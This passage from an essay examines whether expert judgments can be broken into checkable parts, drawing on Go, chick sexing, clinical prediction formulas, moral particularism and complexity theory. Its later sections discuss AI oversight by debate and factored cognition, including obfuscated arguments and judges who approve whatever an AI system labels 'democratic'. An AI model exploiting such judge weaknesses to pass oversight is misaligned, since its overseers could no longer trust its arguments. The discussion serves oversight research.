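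Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes a study of Go by Choi and colleagues. They found that the quality of moves had been fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the improvement levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

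Shin and colleagues found a rough control group in Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new program. The soldiers' play didn't improve significantly, while players with access got better. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it makes it harder to argue that Go players were improving anyway. The chess experiment can't rule out that its players would have improved anyway.

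In 2023 Shin and colleagues also looked at moves that were new to human play. These became more common after AlphaGo and, according to Scientific American, came to contribute more to the quality of play, on average, than familiar moves did. If players had only memorised sequences from a program, their advantage should have faded once a game left them. The researchers concluded that memorisation couldn't fully explain the better moves and was "unlikely" to explain the increase in new ones.

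Other evidence suggests that people copy programs. Researchers replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned without human games. People's moves had increasingly matched the program's, with a steep rise from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the hypothesis that people copy the machine's solutions and then keep using them.

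A move that a player copies from a program can still be new to human play. The player may copy it without understanding it at first, then learn why it is good after using it in dozens of games. The professionals who copied AlphaGo's early corner invasion may not have reached that understanding.

The best sign of understanding would be good play after an opponent leaves the program's line, when the player has to work out alone what the earlier move was for. Shin and colleagues' result on memorisation suggests that Go players can do some of this. It doesn't show that they could explain how, because players can develop a better feel for Go from a program, as they can from a teacher. The measures of quality also rely on a program's evaluations, so they can show that players are getting closer to the program's standard but not how their thinking has changed.

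Go players have had years and any number of positions to learn from, compared with one hour for the chess grandmasters, yet most of the gap between people and machines in Go remains. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* says that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's is 5,185. If both ratings were on exactly the same scale, a player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Players have therefore learned only a small part of what makes these programs strong.

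### Could new words help?

A name for AlphaZero's concept might shorten arguments about the bishop and queen moves, as the term "shoulder hit" does for Go players. Schut and colleagues think a truly new concept may need a new word, because a description in ordinary language will always sound like a mixture of old ideas. Their method produces a vector and a set of example positions, but no written description.

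The researchers did try to connect the vector to existing vocabulary by graphing how it relates to concepts that people have already named. The concept from the bishop example was linked to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. This makes some sense, since White's plan gains space and regains material after the sacrifice. But many plans do both, so the links describe the concept too loosely for a player to tell a new example from a position that merely looks similar.

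More exact language can still describe a different concept from the one a network has. Some of the exact rules that Lin and colleagues wrote for a Leela network, for example, matched its features poorly. Readers might confirm that such a rule applies and wrongly think they had checked the network's reason.

Contrasting examples may convey a concept better than a definition. The positions with the pawn on h6 and on h7 show what matters far more precisely than a phrase such as "exploiting a weakness". Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, which could produce more such contrasts. A player could see how AlphaZero replies if Black ignores the bishop, or what happens if White retreats to another square, and a few of these cases might show where the concept stops applying.

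Even a good name for a concept wouldn't prove that a move is right. In Nim, a player can rely on the binary sum because there is a proof that it works in every position. Nobody has proved anything similar about AlphaZero's concepts, so a name would justify a move only as well as the examples behind it do. The name would also have to mean the same thing to different people. To test this, researchers could teach one concept to several grandmasters separately, then ask each of them to identify it in positions none of them had seen. Schut and colleagues gave every player different concepts, so their results can't show whether two players would agree. They have published all the prototypes from the experiment, so someone else could run this test.

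## Can human experts say what they know?

A grandmaster who learns an idea from AlphaZero's games may find it hard to put into words, and human experts had this trouble long before they could learn from machines. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that people show in performance but can't fully state is usually called *tacit knowledge*.

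Polanyi's first example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is riding a bicycle. A cyclist may ride well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. People also recognise a friend at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of strangers. The British police used a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features to help witnesses build a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others.

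Polanyi thought that people rely on such details without attending to them, and that attending to them spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some parts of a skill, which can help in training, but the learner still has to discover how to put the parts together.

This is a problem for someone who wants to learn the skill, but not always for someone who wants to check a judgment. If a witness picks a man out of a line-up, a fingerprint match can support the identification even though the witness didn't use fingerprints to recognize him.

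### Which tacit knowledge could someone write down?

The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He found that they learned from people who already knew how, in a way more like learning a language than collecting facts. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is whatever nobody has happened to say. The person who has it may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that someone else needs it. Much of what the laser builders had to learn was of this kind. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bound to the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a community. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on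 what the community accepts.

Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He thinks they can't do the same with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a future science of society might change this. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that his evidence shows only that people learn from dealing with one another, not that the knowledge belongs to a collective. If that objection is right, collective knowledge may not be a separate kind of tacit knowledge.

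Whether a chess move wins depends on the rules, not on what any community accepts, so Collins's reason for thinking some knowledge can't be written down doesn't apply. A complete explanation of why the move wins could still be as long as a proof tree.

Collins also points out that all three kinds feel the same to the person who has them. An expert who says a skill can't be put into words may therefore be wrong, and the only way to find out is to try to describe it.

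### Teaching chick sexing in a minute

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the sexes look almost identical for the first month. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, looking at each for less than a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel," a remark from Horsey's paper that is repeated in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*.

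Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of this skill could be written on a sheet of paper. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs of chicks' genitals. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers then noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed it was the right thing to look for.

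They gave the 18 photographs, nine of each sex, to students and university staff who knew nothing about chick sexing. One group sorted them, spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and then sorted them again in a different order. Five professionals, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years, sorted the same photographs.

| Group | Correct | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
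|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Sixteen other novices sorted the photographs twice without instruction, and their accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 percent, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. The instruction also changed which photographs people got wrong. The correlation across photographs between the instructed novices' scores and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

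These figures don't show that a novice can beat a professional after a minute's reading. The photographs came from articles published in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types. The professionals had never seen photographs of this kind, and with a live chick they could vary their finger pressure to bring out the shape of the bump. All five misjudged one photograph in which the camera angle made a concave bump look convex. The novices also had an advantage, because Biederman and Shiffrar had worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test.

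Even 89.8 percent accuracy would have been too low for hatchery work. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers 1 cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97.2 percent of the time to earn anything. At 89.8 percent, a sexer would have lost $26.72 on every 1,000 chicks.

The professionals estimated that they needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy, but 3.3 years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time on rare types. One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than 1,000. So most of the skill seems to fit into a short rule, while the last few percentage points depend on a long list of exceptions. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that the professionals might have learned the rare types much faster from an album of them.

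A novice can check the justification "the bump is round" by looking at an ordinary chick. To check that a chick with "nothing there" is a cockerel, the novice would need to compare it with the right page of an album of examples, if anyone had made one.

### Replacing a judge with a formula

Clinical psychologists, unlike chick sexers, often work from numbers that anyone can read. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked 29 of them to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Many psychologists believed that telling the two apart depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which simple addition would miss.

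Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used these judgments to make a formula for each psychologist:

*ŷ* = *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁ + *c*,

where *x*₁ to *x*₁₁ are a patient's scores. He chose the weights *b*₁ to *b*₁₁ and the constant *c* to bring *ŷ* as close as possible to that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the formula with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula had 0.31. In 86 percent of cases, the formula did better than the psychologist it imitated. That figure stayed the same when Goldberg fitted the formulas to half the patients and tested them on the other half, and it was still 72 percent when he fitted them to only a tenth.

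A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, whereas the formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

Here *r* is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses. *R*ₑ measures how well the best formula of this type predicts the diagnoses, *R*ₛ measures how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, and *G* measures how closely the two formulas agree. *C* measures how closely the psychologist's departures from their formula match real patterns that both formulas miss.

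The averages were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. The psychologist's formula has a correlation of *G* · *R*ₑ = 0.31 with the diagnoses. The psychologist's judgments have only 0.77 of that correlation, or 0.24, plus another 0.05 from the second term. So the psychologists knew something that the formula left out, but it added slightly less accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

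Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancelled out much of the inconsistency, and the average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A rule that Goldberg had published earlier, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, had a correlation of 0.44, higher than even the best psychologist's 0.39. Anyone can check that sum, but a correct sum gives only weak support to a verdict about one patient, because a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in the diagnoses unexplained.

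*Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of many such studies by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, supports Goldberg's finding that formulas can improve on the judges they imitate. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes tested whether the formulas had captured the experts' tacit knowledge. He compared them with formulas whose weights he and a colleague had chosen at random, except for the signs, which they kept so that a score that ought to count in favour of an outcome still did. They also tried giving every score the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcomes.

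| What the judges predicted | Judge | Formula fitted to the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

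Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better every time, so what the judges had learned about the relative importance of the scores added very little to their predictions. These studies show that a short formula can replace a judge in such tasks. They are poor evidence that deep expertise can be compressed, because the judges showed little expertise beyond knowing whether each score should raise or lower the prediction.

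Dawes thinks experts are much better at deciding what to look for than at combining what they find. He describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity barely correlated with how long the patients lived. But they had also recorded particular features of each biopsy, and a formula that combined those features did predict survival. A layperson could check the formula's arithmetic but not the features, since seeing them in a biopsy takes training.

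The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved bank loan officers. They used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for formulas fitted to their judgments. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and 72 percent of the formulas were then more accurate than the loan officers they were fitted to. Predictions based on a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right 80 percent of the time, but nobody had chosen that ratio in advance, so this figure may overstate how well it predicts bankruptcy.

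### What chess masters and nurses see

A formula needs numbers to combine, but much of a chess player's skill lies in what they see on the board before there are any numbers. Kahneman and Klein summarise the classic research in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones at all. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this as pattern recognition. They estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that strong players need about ten years of serious play to acquire them.

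That would mean learning 14 to 27 patterns a day. Reading the whole list at ten seconds per pattern would take 140 to 280 hours. These numbers are estimates, and nobody has written out such a list, but they suggest why a master's knowledge as a whole can't be stated briefly. A single move may still depend on only a few of the patterns, so a master can sometimes justify it briefly to another master.

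People who built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, found that specialists could solve cases but often couldn't state rules that covered them. One solution was to have a program derive the rules from examples a specialist had classified, as Michie's commercial program ExpertEase did. The specialist still had to choose the examples and the features that described them.

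Researchers have had more success when they ask experts about particular cases. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. The researchers took them through specific incidents and found a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and based a training programme on the findings.

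The nurses' knowledge was therefore largely relational in Collins's sense, although it must have felt impossible to explain. A list of signs gives a doctor reasons that can be checked in a particular baby. But a nurse who uses the list may not be as accurate as one who has spent years in the unit, and Kahneman and Klein give no figures comparing the two.

### Reasons that people make up

Experts who do give reasons may be wrong about them. Polanyi describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify the syllables, they named the wrong ones.

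In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that this happens with much more complicated judgments. In one experiment they discuss, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely tended to move towards the view in the essay. When asked, they said they had held the same opinion a week earlier. People who hadn't changed their minds remembered their old opinions accurately. So the first group had changed their minds without noticing, and could hardly have explained why.

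According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked why they did something look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, instead of looking back at what went on in their minds. If the real cause is obvious, their answer will be right, but only because they guessed well. Guessing in this way would explain why people answer such questions so fluently.

Critics have disputed how far this goes. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows also found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that no experimental research programme was continuing the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it was perhaps the most cited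 in recent consciousness studies.

If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, an expert's convincing account of how they reached a judgment is weak evidence that they reached it that way, because people would give such an account in either case. This matters less when someone else can test the reason, as chess players can with a grandmaster's remark about a weak king. A psychologist's reason for thinking that a patient is psychotic is much harder to test, so a listener is more likely to accept it just because it sounds right.

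### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition goes right. His best-known subjects were fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would work out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, first experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

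In their 2009 joint article, Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition, though they had expected to disagree. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. *Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009), a blog post about the article, describes the second condition as enough experience and sufficiently rapid feedback. An expert's confidence doesn't show that either condition is met, because people can feel equally sure when both are missing.

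Chick sexers meet both conditions. A chick's sex is a matter of anatomy, experts checked the birds that trainees had sorted, and hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by accuracy. Chess players also meet them, but less fully, since a player can't tell from a loss alone which move was the mistake. The psychologist in one of Goldberg's examples, who advises callers to a suicide prevention centre, is in a much worse position because she only occasionally hears what happened to a caller. She could work there for years without learning which of her impressions to trust.

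These conditions are reasons to trust the expert, but they don't show whether any one judgment is right. If a sexer is right 98 percent of the time, about 20 chicks in every 1,000 end up in the wrong tray, and someone who knows only the sexer's record can't tell which ones. The same is true of a chess program with an excellent record. When the sexers disagreed about a chick, they checked by cutting it open and looking at its sex organs.

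## Is some competence holistic, so that it does not break into checkable parts?

Researchers traced the nurses' feel for infection to specific signs, and most of the chick sexers' skill to a simple shape. Several philosophers think that some competence is instead *holistic*, meaning that the judgment depends on the whole situation at once and doesn't split into parts that someone could judge separately. If they are right, someone who checks an argument one part at a time may miss whatever makes the judgment correct.

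### Experts who act without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave a well-known account of holistic expertise. Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) describes how people develop it. Novices follow rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as changing gear when the speedometer reaches 10. Advanced beginners also use cues they have learned from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine or, in chess, the look of a weakened king's side. Competent performers choose a plan and use it to decide what to ignore. Proficient performers see the goal immediately but still have to work out how to reach it. Experts immediately see both the goal and how to reach it, and act "without recourse to rules".

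Dreyfus thinks rules can't cover every case because learners meet more situations than anyone can name or define. But he also describes the expert's brain as gradually dividing situations into smaller classes, each with its own response. A skill like that could be a very long list whose entries are easy to check. He and his brother make a stronger claim in *Mind Over Machine*, quoted in Gobet and Chassy's *Expertise and Intuition*, that a player stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole".

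Herbert Simon thought that chess players store patterns that each cover part of a position. A player might learn, for example, that a certain arrangement of pawns near the king makes a bishop sacrifice worth considering. The Dreyfuses objected that most positions contain several such patterns, which may suggest different moves, and that Simon didn't explain how the player chooses between them. He also defined each pattern separately from the rest of the board, which can determine whether the sacrifice works.

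To show how little experts need to calculate, the Dreyfuses had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy reply that the published account doesn't give the exact difference in strength between the players or compare Kaplan's play under these conditions with his normal play. In larger and better controlled experiments, Robbins and colleagues found that a distracting mental task made players choose substantially worse moves.

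Gobet and Chassy accept that experts rely heavily on fast intuition. In one experiment, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved less than 5 percent. But speed doesn't show that a judgment has no parts, because a player who recognised several familiar patterns could be just as fast.

Even if a player judges the position as a whole, someone else may be able to justify the same move in pieces. Deep Blue, which relied on search, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, although Hubert Dreyfus had argued that such programs couldn't play at expert level because they lacked this kind of intuition. Players' holistic judgment can also be poor in positions that a database has solved. When Jansen tested world-class grandmasters on king and queen against king and rook, they took four times as long to win, on average, as with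 best play.

### Beliefs that depend on everything else

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a broader argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that some mental processes, such as those involved in seeing, use only a limited range of information, but that deciding what to believe is different for two reasons. First, any fact might turn out to be relevant to any belief, so even botany could bear on astronomy if someone found the connection. Second, how well the evidence supports a belief depends on properties of the person's whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity.

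Fodor later illustrated the second reason with a trip to Chicago. News that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail there but not a plan to drive. Nobody can tell from the news alone how much it complicates a plan.

His first reason is less of an obstacle to checking than it may seem, because a fact that could have come from anywhere can still support a short argument. A doctor puzzled by a fever might need to know about the patient's holiday, which no standard list of symptoms would include. Once someone mentions the holiday, the doctor can order a blood test for malaria. Finding the relevant fact was the hard part, and the checker doesn't have to repeat that search.

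The second reason is harder to answer. If a scientist prefers a theory because it makes everything else simpler, a critic may have to compare two large sets of beliefs to check whether it does. The problem is milder in chess. A verdict on a position may depend on every piece, but there are at most 32, and no fact outside the game can change the result with best play.

### Moral judgments without principles

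Moral particularists make a similar claim about right and wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they hold that an action's moral status depends on how its relevant features fit together in a particular context, and that moral principles don't determine it. They hold this mainly because principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too.

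Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give the example of people who hear that someone broke a promise and judge that the action was wrong. They decide it was right when they learn that breaking the promise saved a life, then return to their first view when they learn that many more people died as a result.

Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, argues that the same fact can support a conclusion in one case and count against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. Particularists conclude that a person can't judge each feature separately and then add up the results.

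Particularists disagree about how far to take their view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible version allows that there may be some moral principles but denies that good moral thinking depends on them. On this version, a morally sensitive person would need principles at most as "crutches".

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If right actions had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would not help a learner judge the next case, so there must be some pattern. Dancy's point can still hold, because a pattern can include facts that count in different directions depending on the circumstances.

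A particularist could answer that learners pick up a pattern that is visible only in moral terms, such as cruelty. But people also learn what cruelty is from examples of what people do, so the same question arises about cruelty. The argument that a learnable competence must follow some pattern seems strong to that extent.

But the pattern needn't be short. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without search. It learned a pattern from examples, and its 270 million parameters specify that pattern exactly. Reading them at one per second would take more than eight years. A moral competence could likewise follow a regular pattern that is impossible to write down as a useful set of principles.

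A rule can also be longer or shorter than an argument about one case. A rule in the form of an album of chick types would be long, but one page of it might settle a particular case. The rule "the answer is yes if an odd number of features are present" is short, but applying it to a case means looking at every feature.

### Splitting hard questions into small ones

Some proposals for supervising AI systems assume that hard questions can be broken into parts. The *factored cognition* hypothesis holds that people can answer such questions by working on many small, mostly independent pieces. In the comments on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis.

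In the strong version, a person can take any question and either answer it correctly or split it into smaller questions and combine their answers correctly. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree of smaller questions and answers that a person can verify, though someone else may have to find the tree. The person verifies it by checking the answers at the ends of the tree and checking that each larger answer follows from the smaller ones.

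Shah thinks that *iterated amplification* needs the strong version. In that method, an AI system learns from a person who splits up questions and has earlier versions of the system help with the pieces. Debate needs only the weak version, but the debaters have to be capable enough to find the tree.

Chess verdicts satisfy the weak version because each one has a proof tree, though the tree is usually far too large to read. A debate can avoid reading the whole tree by following a single path through it, but this doesn't always work because of obfuscated arguments.

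Demski doubts that the weak version holds for every question with a correct answer. He compares it to the claim that every problem belongs to PSPACE, which would need far more support than Shah's assumptions provide. He also worries about judges who make predictable mistakes. He imagines a person who is supposed to check the length of a delivery route but approves any route an AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful".

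Demski suggests assuming instead that every bad proposal or argument has a *defeater*, an explanation of what is wrong with it that a person can understand. In his example, an AI system advises someone to spend $100 on a kitten. A second system objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten. The person can follow this exchange without a complete theory of what makes a purchase good, much as people can revise their view of a broken promise without a complete theory of ethics.

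But a good argument might also have an objection that is false but convincing. Shah points out that if every good argument had one, no way of scoring the debate could guarantee that honesty was the only stable strategy. Demski hopes that sound objections will be easier to find than false ones. He has no proof of this, and it could fail for judgments that experts themselves can't explain.

Morality may be an especially hard case. In a comment on *Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo 2021), Charlie Steiner argues that debate suits Go because everyone knows the rules and how to score the result, but that for debate to settle moral questions, people would already have to be able to recognise a good moral argument. A particularist would add that recognising one takes a judgment about the whole case, however many smaller questions are answered first.

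Another commenter suggests having people judge each step of a mathematical proof without seeing the earlier steps. A longer proof would then have more steps, but they wouldn't have to be harder to judge. Nobody knows whether other arguments can be checked this way, and Saunders and colleagues' results with single steps are discouraging. Ngo doesn't expect debate to draw out everything an AI system knows. Even cooperative people can't easily pass on knowledge that rests on "finely-honed intuitions". He thinks debate would be useful even if it drew out only part of what the debaters know.

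### How many features does a verdict depend on?

Complexity theory has a measure that makes part of this dispute exact. Suppose a case *x* consists of *n* yes-or-no features, and a rule *f* gives the verdict. A set *S* of those features settles the verdict if

*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every case *y* that has the same features as *x* in *S*.

A set of features *S* settles a case if nothing outside *S* could change the answer. The rule's *certificate complexity* for that case is the size of the smallest such set. With 1,000 features, three simple rules have very different certificate complexities.

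| Rule for answering "yes" | Features needed to show "yes" | Features needed to show "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is present | 1 | 1,000 |
| Most are present | 501 | 500 |
| An odd number are present | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first rule shows that a judgment can be easy to check in one direction and hard in the other. If the features are possible faults in a bridge, one serious crack shows that the bridge is unsafe, but showing that it is safe means ruling out all 1,000 faults. Demski's proposal uses the easy direction, because it requires only an explanation of what is wrong.

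The broken promise works in a similar way, if the three facts in the story are the only ones that matter. If breaking the promise cost many more lives than it saved, that is enough to show it was wrong, because that fact overrides everything else. To show that breaking the promise was right, someone would need two facts: that it saved a life and that it didn't cost many more. To show that it was wrong just because it broke a promise, someone would have to rule out every possible exception, even if there were 1,000 of them. So exceptions to exceptions can mean that a verdict needs a long justification even when each fact is easy to understand.

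The third rule, the odd-number rule, is holistic in the strongest sense. Every feature matters in every case, and whether a feature counts for or against "yes" depends on all the others. Most possible rules are nearly as holistic. If a rule for 1,000 features were chosen at random, someone would almost certainly need 995 of them to settle a typical case. But nobody could learn such a rule from examples, because the verdicts on old cases would be no guide to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument therefore excludes nearly all of these rules, but not the odd-number rule, which someone can learn from one sentence.

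### When a sample is enough

A verdict that depends on hundreds of features may still be easy to check approximately. Suppose the verdict is "yes" if most of 1,000 features favour it, and 600 do. A checker who picks 100 different features at random will find a majority in favour about 98 percent of the time. If only 400 features favoured "yes", the sample would wrongly show a majority less than 2 percent of the time.

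Sampling can also work when the checker makes mistakes. If the checker misjudges one feature in ten at random, the chance of finding a majority falls only to about 94 percent. Mistakes matter much more under the odd-number rule. Missing a single feature can leave the answer completely undetermined, as in the debate about ten switches. Even someone who checks all 1,000 features, with a 99.9 percent chance of judging each one correctly, will get the final answer right only about 57 percent of the time.

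This way of checking a majority works only if the checker can judge each feature alone and the person or system defending the verdict does not choose the sample. If only 400 of the 1,000 features favour "yes", a defender who chooses the sample can still pick 100 that all do and leave out the 600 that don't.

The features also have to count about equally. A random sample of facts about a chess position might favour White but miss the one black piece that is about to give checkmate. The majority also has to be large enough to detect. If 510 features favour "yes" and 490 don't, a sample of 100 is little better than a coin toss, and the checker would need to look at roughly 900 to be as confident as before.

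Holists can challenge the first assumption. If a weakness near the king matters only while the queens are on the board, a checker who sees only the weakness can't tell which side it favours. Treating the weakness and the queens as one combined feature works when each interaction involves only a few features. But 1,000 features form 499,500 possible pairs, and if a judgment depends on exact combinations of hundreds of features, there may be no useful set of small pieces to sample.

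### Finding the smallest sufficient reason

A short certificate may exist without anyone being able to find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for machine-learning models. It defines a *sufficient reason* as a set of input features that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are, which is the same as a certificate for one case. In its example, a journal's automatic system rejects a submission because it has more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 points. If those two features are a sufficient reason, improving the content would not have changed the result.

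Smaller reasons are usually more informative, so Barceló and colleagues asked how hard it is to tell whether a model's output has a sufficient reason with at most *k* features. This is easy for a *perceptron*, a model that adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose four features with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are all present and the threshold is 6. The two largest weights add up to 7, so those two features guarantee a "yes" even if the others disappear, while no single feature would be enough. A computer can find the smallest reason for any perceptron by ranking the features and taking them from the top until they guarantee the output.

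The problem gets harder for other kinds of model.

| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Deciding whether a reason of at most *k* features exists |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Neural network with hidden layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is a counterexample, a case that shares the chosen features but gets a different output from the network. Showing that none exists may require a search through all the ways of changing the remaining features. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with a further step, such as whether there is a set of features that keeps the output the same however the others change. An ideal debate with one turn each could settle such a question, with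 one side naming the set and the other looking for a counterexample.

Trying every possibility quickly becomes infeasible. With 1,000 features there are about 166 million sets of three, and checking one set by brute force would mean running the network on 2⁹⁹⁷ cases.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) later showed that deciding whether a small reason exists is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the reason only has to hold for limited changes to the input. This is true for both continuous and discrete inputs.

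These theorems concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. Many outputs of a trained network may have short reasons that a computer can find quickly. The theorems also don't show that reasons are long, since an output could depend on only three features even if finding them takes far too long.

The definition is also stricter than most people need, because the output must stay the same under every change to the other features, including combinations that never occur. Someone could instead fix the proposed features, fill in the rest at random 1,000 times, and count how often the output stays the same. This estimates the share across all combinations to within about three percentage points and doesn't require looking inside the network. But it could miss a rare exception, and it would be misleading if real cases looked nothing like the random ones.

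A sufficient reason can also explain a wrong answer. It guarantees that the network will give the same output whenever certain features are present, but someone still has to show that those features make the output correct. If the network errs because it relies on a few bad features, the smallest sufficient reason may help a person notice. But when the network is right because of a complicated interaction among features, even the smallest sufficient reason may be nearly as long as the full input.

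### When a simpler model does as well

Instead of explaining a complicated model, people can look for a simpler one that is about as accurate. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) investigated when such a model is likely to exist. They use the term *Rashomon set* for all the models whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible. If this set is large, it may well include a simple model.

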